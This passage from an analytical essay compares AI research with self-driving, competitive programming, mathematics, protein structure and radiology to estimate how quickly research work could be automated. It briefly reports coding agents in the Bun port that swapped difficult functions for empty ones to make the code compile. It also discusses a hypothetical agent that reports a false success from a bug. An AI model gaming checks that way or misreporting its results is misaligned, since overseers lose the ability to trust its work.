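Simulation could replace only some of the driving on real roads. By July 2019 Waymo's software had driven 10 billion miles in simulation, but the company's public driverless service was still more than a year away. A simulator can replay a known situation with thousands of variations, but it omits situations that nobody has thought of or recorded, and its pedestrians may not react to the car as real ones would.

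Regulation explains little of the early delay. Arizona welcomed driverless testing, yet Waymo kept people behind the wheel of most of its cars there until 2020. A 2017 Texas law allowed cars without a human driver, but Tesla kept safety monitors in its robotaxis there until 2026. Both companies had permission to run driverless cars years before they trusted their cars to drive unsupervised.

Regulators had more influence once services were running. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. In both this case and the freeway ban, the regulator acted because a car had failed, so delays in getting permission can be partly due to the technology's limitations.

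In the 2025 interview, Karpathy blamed Waymo's small fleet mainly on poor economics. He said he didn't know the details, but he suspected that remote staff were more involved than passengers realised, which would mean that people were still doing some of the work out of sight.

Self-driving cars are getting cheaper. Waymo introduced a less expensive model, the Ojai, in May 2026, and Tesla sells its two-seat Cybercab for $29,990, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). But someone still has to build, charge, clean and repair every car. Sriram's *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* reports that Lyft's finance chief expects robotaxis to take "a long time" to reach a meaningful scale because of hardware, regulation, operations and a public backlash against AI.

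Limited capability was probably the main obstacle to self-driving cars from 2009 to 2020. Since then, cost, permission and the remaining rare failures have all slowed expansion, and their effects are hard to separate. The first period is the better guide to the pace of automating AI research, because a company that automates its own research doesn't have to build a car for each copy of its AI or ask a city for permission to run it.

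### Does research need the same reliability?

Karpathy thinks production software, the code that real services depend on, also needs many nines of reliability. He makes an exception for "vibe coding", in which people let AI write a program and barely look at the code. But a mistake in an important system could leak millions of people's Social Security numbers, and he considers the possible harm from bad software almost unlimited.

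Patel objected that self-driving engineers spent much of the decade on basic perception and common sense, which current AI models already have. Moving a model to a new job might then be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was only partly persuaded, because he thought the models still had many gaps. He readily accepted another of Patel's objections, that running one more copy of a model costs far less than building one more car.

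Karpathy's opinion of coding agents improved soon afterwards. The blogger thezvi recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that he had found them of little help while building nanochat, a small imitation of ChatGPT. In January 2026 Karpathy wrote on X that between November and December he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself to leaving about 80% to agents. In February he wrote that coding agents basically hadn't worked before December and basically had since.

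But he still stood by his argument about nines, and he warned that the agents made subtle conceptual errors and that programmers who cared about their code should watch them closely. This resembles a car that does most of the driving while a person watches the road. Coding agents reached that stage very quickly, but Tesla's cars spent years at it.

Progress in self-driving may also underestimate the pace of automating AI research, because AI can now do some of the work. The same blog post argues that AI already speeds up AI research, so the next ten years are unlikely to resemble the last ten. Even if each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, later nines will take less time if the work gets faster.

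The main reply to Karpathy is that most research isn't like production software. If an AI agent writes a training script that crashes, nobody gets hurt, and the lab loses some computing time and reruns the experiment. An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful if someone can tell which attempts failed. On this view, AI research doesn't need eight nines of reliability, or even three, so the years developers spent making self-driving cars reliable are irrelevant to it.

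This reply works only for errors that somebody notices. Suppose an agent runs the easy-first training experiment, and a bug gives the easy-first model extra text. The score goes up, and the agent reports a success. Nobody has a reason to repeat the experiment, and repeating it with the same code would give the same wrong answer. The lab may then use the method in a large training run.

An AI research agent's mistakes can be harder to correct than a self-driving car's. A crash is hard to miss, so engineers can investigate it and fix the cause, but they can't do that for a wrong conclusion that nobody notices.

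Human researchers make unnoticed mistakes too, and AI has progressed anyway. A research agent only has to be about as reliable as the people it replaces, who are far less than 99.999999% reliable. Other researchers may also catch an error when they try to build on the result. So the counter-reply shows that how reliable research must be depends on how likely someone is to catch a mistake before it does much damage, not that research must be as reliable as driving.

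### What driving predicts for AI research

The history of self-driving cars predicts a gap of several years between good demonstrations and unsupervised work for research tasks where mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to notice. Waymo took about six years to go from giving Karpathy a perfect ride to offering the public a driverless service.

Tesla's pace of about two years per nine, or tenfold reduction in errors, gives another way to estimate the gap. If an agent reaches an unnoticed wrong conclusion in one project out of ten, and a laboratory would stop checking its work at one in a thousand, the agent needs two more nines, which would take about four years at Tesla's pace. If the laboratory would accept one in a hundred, it would take about two years. These error rates are invented, and the pace rests on one person's rough recollection, so the calculation is only as good as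 a forecaster's own estimates of both.

AI could close the gap faster than this by helping to improve its own reliability. Progress could also be slower than in driving, because engineers can't learn from errors they never discover.

The comparison also suggests which research tasks people would stop supervising first. Waymo began with suburban streets and is still struggling with freeways. A laboratory might let agents run routine comparisons of small models on their own, while people continue to check any result that could change the next large training run.

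## Competitive programming and the job of software engineering

AI got better at programming contests and at paid programming in the same years, often with the same models. Comparing the two comes close to a natural experiment on how much longer it takes for AI to change a job than to win a contest. The comparison is imperfect because contests reward clever algorithms, which most paid programming seldom needs, but the two kinds of programming have far more in common than chess and driving do.

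### From the middle of the field to a perfect score

A contest programmer gets an exact description of a problem with a few sample inputs and outputs, and writes a short program to solve it. A computer runs the program on hidden tests and accepts it only if every output is right and the program stays within time and memory limits.

Codeforces, a website that holds these contests, gives participants ratings much like those of chess players. If two people have ratings *a* and *b*, the chance that the first finishes above the second is

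P = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A contestant rated 400 points above another has a 91% chance of finishing higher. Codeforces adds up these chances over everyone in a contest to predict each person's rank, then raises the ratings of those who beat the prediction and lowers the ratings of the rest. The best human contestants have reached about 4,000.

In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode placed around the middle of the field in ten Codeforces contests, with an estimated rating of 1,238. It wrote up to a million programs for each problem, threw away those that failed the sample tests, grouped the rest by how they behaved and submitted no more than ten.

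OpenAI's o1 reached a rating of 1,673 in 2024. That December, OpenAI announced o3, which reached 2,724, higher than about 99.8% of participants. By the formula above, o1 would finish ahead of o3 in about one contest in 400. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Rohaninejad and colleagues, 2025) credits the gains to more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each problem. As in mathematics, the models could learn from answers scored by a computer.

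The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the main contest for university teams, who have five hours to solve a set of problems. Participants come from nearly 3,000 universities (Google DeepMind, 2025). At the world finals in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, according to The Decoder. The best human team solved 11. OpenAI says that its system had the same time limit as the students and that an official ICPC judge evaluated its submissions.

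AI therefore went from the middle of the Codeforces field to beating every team at the ICPC finals in about three and a half years. Its score at the finals was perfect, so later finals can only show whether other systems match it. People kept winning a little longer in contests without a known best answer. In July 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat an OpenAI model in a ten-hour final run by the Japanese site AtCoder, where programs compete to find the best solution to a hard optimisation problem.

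### What happened at work

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

OpenAI had announced o3 before this trial began, but the developers mostly used other models. The result is now out of date because the models and tools have changed a great deal since then.

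Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. For those ten, tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, tasks with AI took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out zero effect.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. So the experiment probably missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most.

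Company records avoid this problem but have others. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review and merge into the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

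Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but some of that rise might have happened without AI. The main estimate is a 46% gain, based on comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. Two stricter methods give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He et al. argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

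The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so people don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The company paid for AI tools without limits on their use, so most companies would probably gain less.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because developers from the same year might have been using AI privately.

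The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. The table shows output after adopting all three, relative to output before.

| What developers produced | Multiple of earlier output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
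| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, but even the rise in releases may overstate the benefit to users. Demirer and colleagues checked four app marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but no rise in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

An earlier estimate shows a similar gap for a larger group. According to the data release for *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), AI writes about 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised programmers' quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

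### Where the gains go

Contest problems state everything a correct program must do, while bug reports often leave much of it out. Programmers fill the gaps by asking colleagues or knowing what the project's users want. The people who built the main coding benchmarks ran into this problem when they turned real bug reports into tests.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests score its change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

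Those flawed problems make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. The audit also showed that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory, so a high score could partly reflect what a model had seen in training.

OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken ones, which was possible because some tests accepted incomplete fixes.

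Even sound tests miss things that matter to a project's maintainers. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes written by AI and 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, so METR counted a 68% approval rate as a full score. An AI whose changes they approved 34% of the time would therefore score 50%.

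After this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the original problem. The comparison puts AI at a disadvantage, because each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to the review. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the failures. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share rejected may well be lower now.

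Existing code makes the job harder too. Contest programmers start with an empty file, but employees usually have to fit their work into code that other people wrote years ago for reasons nobody recorded. At the company with the doubling target, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. (The newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference.)

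Someone then has to review the extra code. At the same company, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

The share of changes that developers later undid stayed about the same, so quality didn't collapse. But that measure misses many bugs, and it misses code that will be hard to change later. It isn't clear whether the human reviews had been unnecessary or whether skipping them will cause problems for the company.

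Demirer and colleagues describe the whole pattern with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input to a job can replace another. An elasticity of zero means the inputs are needed in fixed proportions. The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, so extra code is a poor substitute for the time people spend reviewing it and preparing releases.

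Suppose that code and review count equally towards finished changes, and people do the same amount of reviewing as before. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, twice as much code gives 21% more finished changes, and unlimited code gives only 26% more. If preparing a release depends on human work in the same way, even unlimited code gives only about 10% more releases.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

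Some of these obstacles disappear when a job comes with exact requirements and good tests. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which automatically catches many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. He estimated that translating the 535,496 lines of Zig would take three engineers about a year.

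*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a rewrite that took 11 days in May, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak. It would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner first spent three hours with Claude writing a translation guide and tested it on three files. One copy of Claude then translated each file, and two others checked it for mistakes. Agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and the failing tests until the new version passed the whole test suite.

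Sumner still had plenty to do. The agents overwrote one another's work, and when he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He changed their instructions each time instead of repairing the code by hand.

The translation introduced 19 known bugs that the tests missed, all since fixed. In one, a line that looked the same in both languages ran in every Zig version but was left out of the finished Rust version, so part of the program silently stopped working.

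Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he had a reason to present the project favourably. Willison (2026) examined his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found good evidence that it contained the Rust version, so people were already relying on the translated code. But when Sumner published his account in July, almost two months after the port, Bun's users could get the Rust version only as a preview.

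Bun shows how far AI can get on a very large job, but most jobs have less to check against. The old program defined what the new one should do, so nobody had to decide which features Bun should have. The old program's tests also contained more than a million checks that worked for either language.

Broader but less solid evidence also suggests that the gap is closing. Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor finished work that other AI models estimated would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. In METR's survey of technical workers, respondents said AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in its first trial had been.

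### How long was the lag?

If contest mastery began in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, its effects on programmers' output took roughly a year to appear. METR's first trial, in early 2025, found a slowdown, while its second, which began in August 2025, suggested a speedup. In April 2026, 16 months after the o3 announcement, pull requests at the company with the doubling target reached twice their earlier level.

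The choice of dates matters a lot, since counting from the ICPC finals instead would cut those 16 months to seven. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40% among its users, and programmers had it long before AI was good at contests. Broadly, large gains in the amount of code came about six to eighteen months after AI reached the top of contest programming.

The lag is longer for finished software, and nobody knows yet how long. Releases rose by only 30% among developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, and the use of new apps hadn't risen.

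Part of the delay probably came from people learning to use the tools. At the company, a developer's output was about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months with AI and double the earlier level after nine. But the models also improved during those months, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. If practice explains most of the rise, a better model alone won't remove the delay.

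Either way, this was much faster than self-driving, where Waymo's lag was about six years. Companies could use coding agents that still made many mistakes, because programmers could reject bad code before it did harm.

### From software to AI research

AI researchers spend much of their time writing and debugging code, so these results apply to them quite directly. The open question is how much the rest of their work limits the gain. METR (2026) models this for a researcher who divides her time between coding and everything else, and who can change that division once AI makes coding faster:

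U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

*U* is her overall uplift, β is the share of time she spent coding before AI, *g* is how many times faster she now codes, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If she spent half her time coding and AI makes her ten times faster at it, the formula gives these results.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Overall uplift (U) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 |
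| 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 5.5 |

At zero, this becomes the earlier formula for speeding up part of a job. At 2, the researcher can largely replace thinking with code, for example by testing fifty variants of an idea instead of reasoning her way to the best three, though that would also take more computing power. METR doesn't know which value is right for AI research, so it tries a range. The 0.25 from ordinary software is a reasonable starting point, but it measures a different kind of work.

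There are reasons to expect a higher value in a laboratory. Researchers often write code for a single experiment and then abandon it, so untidy code that a maintainer would reject may be good enough. They also use what they build, so they don't have to wait for customers to discover it. But the software that runs large training runs is shared and complicated, and mistakes in it can be expensive.

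Review is likely to be a bottleneck in both software engineering and AI research. If agents double the number of experiments, someone has to check twice as many results or accept some of them unchecked. Laboratories report the share of their code that AI writes, but that share measures an early stage of the work, where the gains in ordinary software were largest, and is weak evidence of how much faster research is going.

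The research tasks most like the Bun port are those where a working version already exists, such as moving training code to a new kind of chip while keeping its output the same. AI could take over this work about as fast as it mastered contests. The experiment that trains on easier passages first is more like an ordinary software job. An agent could write code in minutes that passes every test, yet the two models might still differ in something besides the order of their training text. Someone would have to think of that possibility before writing a test for it.

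## Research mathematics, protein structure and radiology

Games and driving are extreme cases, and research mathematics, protein structure prediction and radiology lie somewhere between them. Mathematicians work on unanswered questions, but they can check an answer once they have one. Researchers predicting protein structures had a large stock of known structures and a contest that tested their predictions on new ones. AI programs for radiology had excellent test scores almost a decade ago, yet demand for radiologists has kept growing.

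### Checking a new proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and rely on one another to find mistakes, which can take months. They can instead write proofs in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. Lean's check is nearly as reliable a signal as the result of a chess game, but it covers only the exact statement that someone typed in. A person still has to make sure that this is the statement mathematicians care about.

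Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than writing it in English. In one example from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model resolved a conjecture about distances between points in an 18-page proof. The Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

### Sixty-eight open problems

That conjecture came from Paul Erdős, a mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems before he died in 1996. AI companies like to announce solutions to them, but while some of the problems are central to whole branches of mathematics, others are easy ones that nobody had bothered with, and a few had already been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*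 reports that the model had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, didn't know about.

Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the hardest and most interesting problems still open in August 2026. He picked 68, about a tenth of the total. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It succeeds only if it produces a Lean proof or disproof that passes an automatic check.

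GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath's hardest level was therefore a poor predictor of its performance on open problems. The budget may exaggerate the gap, since a model that found the right idea could still run out of money while writing it in Lean.

Epoch AI also let Astra try again with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three more.

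| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra succeeded in 14 of about 190 attempts, and ten of those successes were on the same two problems. Most problems seem to have been either easy for Astra or far too hard for it.

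A successful attempt usually cost a few hundred dollars, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Epoch AI could run so many failed attempts because Lean rejected them without anyone having to read them. In a field where experts had to judge each attempt, paying them might have cost more than the computing.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of the new solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

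### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced largely by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Some of the model's claimed results would be major advances. One is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which says where a certain function can equal zero. The weaker version would still rule out zeros in a large region where nobody had been able to exclude them. Another is a faster method for multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers. The number of steps in the best known method grew roughly as *n* to the power 2.37, and the new method would cut the power to 2.25. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) cites a count by which the release settled 90 of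 the top 500 open problems in mathematics, but notes that the faster multiplication method has no practical use yet.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. OpenAI claims progress on about 9% of the problems. It hasn't said which ones the model failed to solve, so nobody outside the company can tell what kinds it tends to fail on.

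The results that came with Lean code deserve the most confidence. At release, only 127 of the 372 results did, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). By late November the share was about 42%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof.

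The status of the rest is unclear. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. thezvi argues that the model must check its work fairly well, because many mathematicians are eager to find mistakes but have found few. That argument is weaker for papers that are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

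News outlets also disagreed about whether OpenAI's independent advisory group had endorsed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* called them confirmed, while International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them. The group's statement, quoted in ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, called the release the beginning of a process of human understanding, which fits the second report better.

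A valid Lean proof can still leave mathematicians unsure why a result is true. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the paper's argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution. If so, the computer verified the answer, but mathematicians who read the paper to learn why it is true may be studying a different argument.

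### Did AI choose the questions?

Mostly, people chose the questions and AI answered them. Erdős posed the problems in Epoch AI's set and Bloom selected them. ČT24 reports that OpenAI's team assembled its own collections of unsolved problems to test the model, and the company then decided which results to publish.

OpenAI's model may have posed some of the problems itself. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected this because some questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked about this, so the suspicion is weak evidence. thezvi, who is impressed by the results, accepts that nobody has yet shown AI to be better than people at forming conjectures.

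How much the model did on its own is also in dispute. OpenAI says that a single prompt to a single AI agent produced nearly every paper, but Sutherland considers such claims unverified until others can repeat the results with the model. Two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem accused OpenAI of using their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Some experts also told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI paper used other mathematicians' recent ideas without properly citing them.

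Many mathematicians object that a list of solved problems is the wrong goal. In *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit argues that mathematicians credit one another for solving problems because solutions usually bring new understanding, and that OpenAI collected the solutions without providing much understanding. Twenty-eight winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, made a similar complaint in an open letter after the Navier–Stokes announcement.

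To solve a hard problem, a model has to judge which approach to try, which intermediate results would help and when to give up. It gets feedback on these decisions, because a bad one leads to a proof that doesn't work, but it gets no comparable feedback on whether a theorem was worth proving.

AI still moved quickly from mathematics contests to research. Models reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. OpenAI announced its result on Erdős's distance conjecture ten months later, in May 2026, and published the 722 manuscripts five months after that. AI took about as long to go from winning programming contests to greatly increasing the amount of code people write. Self-driving cars took far longer to go from good demonstrations to public service.

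### What made AlphaFold possible

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so they have long wanted to predict it from the order alone.

CASP, short for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a contest that has run every two years since 1994. Laboratories supply proteins whose shapes they have measured but not yet published, so contestants cannot look up the answers or tune a program to fit them. Contestants see only the order of the amino acids and submit predicted shapes, which independent assessors compare with the measurements.

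The main score compares the predicted position of each amino acid with its measured position, in ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre):

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁, P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. If 60% are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is about 84. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

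For about a decade, the best scores on the hardest proteins stayed around 40. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised this to nearly 60 in 2018. In 2020 a redesigned version had a median score of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall.

AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held about 170,000 measured structures by then. It also used the amino acid sequences of related proteins from other species. Positions in a chain that tend to change together during evolution are probably close together in the folded shape, because a change in one has to fit the other. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the main training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised AI chips.

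The archive supplied the examples, and CASP showed which methods worked on proteins whose structures nobody could have memorised. But the archive dates from 1971 and CASP from 1994, so neither was enough without a better learning method. As in chess, that method took decades to arrive, and progress was then very fast.

AlphaFold estimates its own error for each part of a protein, so its users don't need it to be right every time. Biologists can ignore the doubtful parts or measure them in the laboratory. This made AlphaFold useful almost at once, and by 2022 DeepMind had published more than 200 million predicted structures.

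Drug discovery hasn't sped up nearly as much. A drug usually works by attaching to a protein, and a slightly wrong shape at that spot can mislead a chemist. Karelina, Noh and Dror (2023) used AlphaFold's structures to predict how known drugs attach to their targets. The predictions were much less accurate than those made from laboratory structures and not significantly better than those made from older computer models. (AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts proteins and drug molecules together.)

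Even with a perfect structure, a company wouldn't know whether blocking the protein cures the disease, or what else the drug does to the body. Companies find that out in clinical trials, which take years, and about nine in ten of the drugs they test in people never reach the market. CASP scored structure prediction, which is one step in developing a drug, and AI took over that step without removing the slowest ones.

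### Why radiologists still have jobs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Early results seemed to support him. In 2017 researchers at Stanford presented CheXNet, a program trained on about 112,000 chest X-rays. On a test of 420 images, it detected pneumonia better than the average of four radiologists.

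But employment of radiologists grew. In a 2025 essay for the magazine *Works in Progress*, Deena Mousa reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology that year. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to a *New York Times* report from May 2025. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

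Hospitals have adopted AI. The Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, and American regulators had cleared more than 900 AI products for radiology by mid-2025. These tools mostly measure organs, mark suspicious areas or move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and a radiologist still signs the report.

One reason for the gap is that scans don't come with verified diagnoses. Confirming a diagnosis may require a biopsy or months of following the patient. CheXNet was trained on labels, some of them wrong, that software had extracted from old radiology reports.

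Good scores also failed to carry over from one hospital to another. In 2018 Zech and colleagues trained a program to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospital systems. Given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, it identified the one with pneumonia 93% of the time in those systems but only 82% in a third. The program could tell which hospital an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was much more common at one than at the other, so it could score well partly by recognising the hospital.

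Radiology also requires high reliability, because a missed tumour can kill someone. False alarms are a problem too. Suppose 5 in 1,000 women at a screening clinic have breast cancer, and a program is right about 90% of the women who have it and 90% of those who don't. It flags four or five of the women with cancer and about 100 of the healthy ones. Roughly 96% of its alarms are false, so a doctor has to check every one.

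Testing also takes years. The Swedish MASAI trial, which began in 2021, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden, but in the AI group only one read the scans the program rated low-risk. This cut readings by 44%. The final results, published in January 2026, showed that no more cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group than in the other group. Hinton was therefore partly right about reading images, but it took ten years to get this evidence for a single kind of scan.

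Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job, taking up 36% of radiologists' time in a study Mousa cites. The rest went to tasks such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI read every image instantly and nothing else changed, a radiologist could do only about 1.6 times as much work. Doctors have ordered more scans as scanning has become faster and cheaper, which used up some of the time saved. Insurance and liability rules also favour keeping a doctor in charge, but they can't explain why programs did worse at unfamiliar hospitals.

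### Which field is nearest to AI research?

Of the three fields, protein structure is the most like AI research in how results are checked. AI researchers usually test a model on examples it hasn't seen, much as CASP did, and they can rarely prove that a method is better. A model may also score well without doing what they care about, just as an accurate protein structure may not lead to a drug.

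Mathematics comes closest to AI research in how reliable the work must be. A wrong proof doesn't injure anyone, but other people may build on it before they notice the mistake. The sign error in OpenAI's release spoiled three manuscripts, and a bug in a training experiment could mislead a laboratory in the same way.

Experiments in AI research most resemble those used to develop AlphaFold in the time and resources they need, because DeepMind was doing AI research. To test a new design, its staff had to train a network, which took days and many chips. An attempt at an open mathematics problem usually needs fewer resources, while a medical trial can take years. But people designed AlphaFold, so its success shows how fast AI can take over a scientific task, not how fast it can take over the research that produces such systems.

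Mathematics is again the best match for judgment, since researchers in both fields have to decide which questions are worth the effort. The record in mathematics suggests that AI will answer well-defined research questions some time before it can choose them well. It doesn't show how long AI will take to learn to choose them, because AI has hardly begun to do so in mathematics either.

Radiology shows how a forecast can go wrong, though it isn't the closest match to AI research on any of the four causes. Hinton predicted the future of the whole job from progress on reading images, which took up about a third of it. Coding probably takes up a larger share of AI research, so automating it should matter more.

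## How much of AI research can be checked quickly and cheaply

AI mastered games, contest mathematics and contest programming quickly once researchers had methods that could learn from automatic scores. Anyone who expects AI research to follow the same path has to ask how much of it a computer can score. Epoch AI's list of research tasks is a good place to start, but it groups tasks by stage in the research loop, and one stage can involve very different checks. The Run stage, for example, includes monitoring training runs. An engineer who repairs a broken run can see within minutes whether it has restarted, but may have to wait until the run ends to learn whether the repair harmed the model.

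### From a timer to a guess

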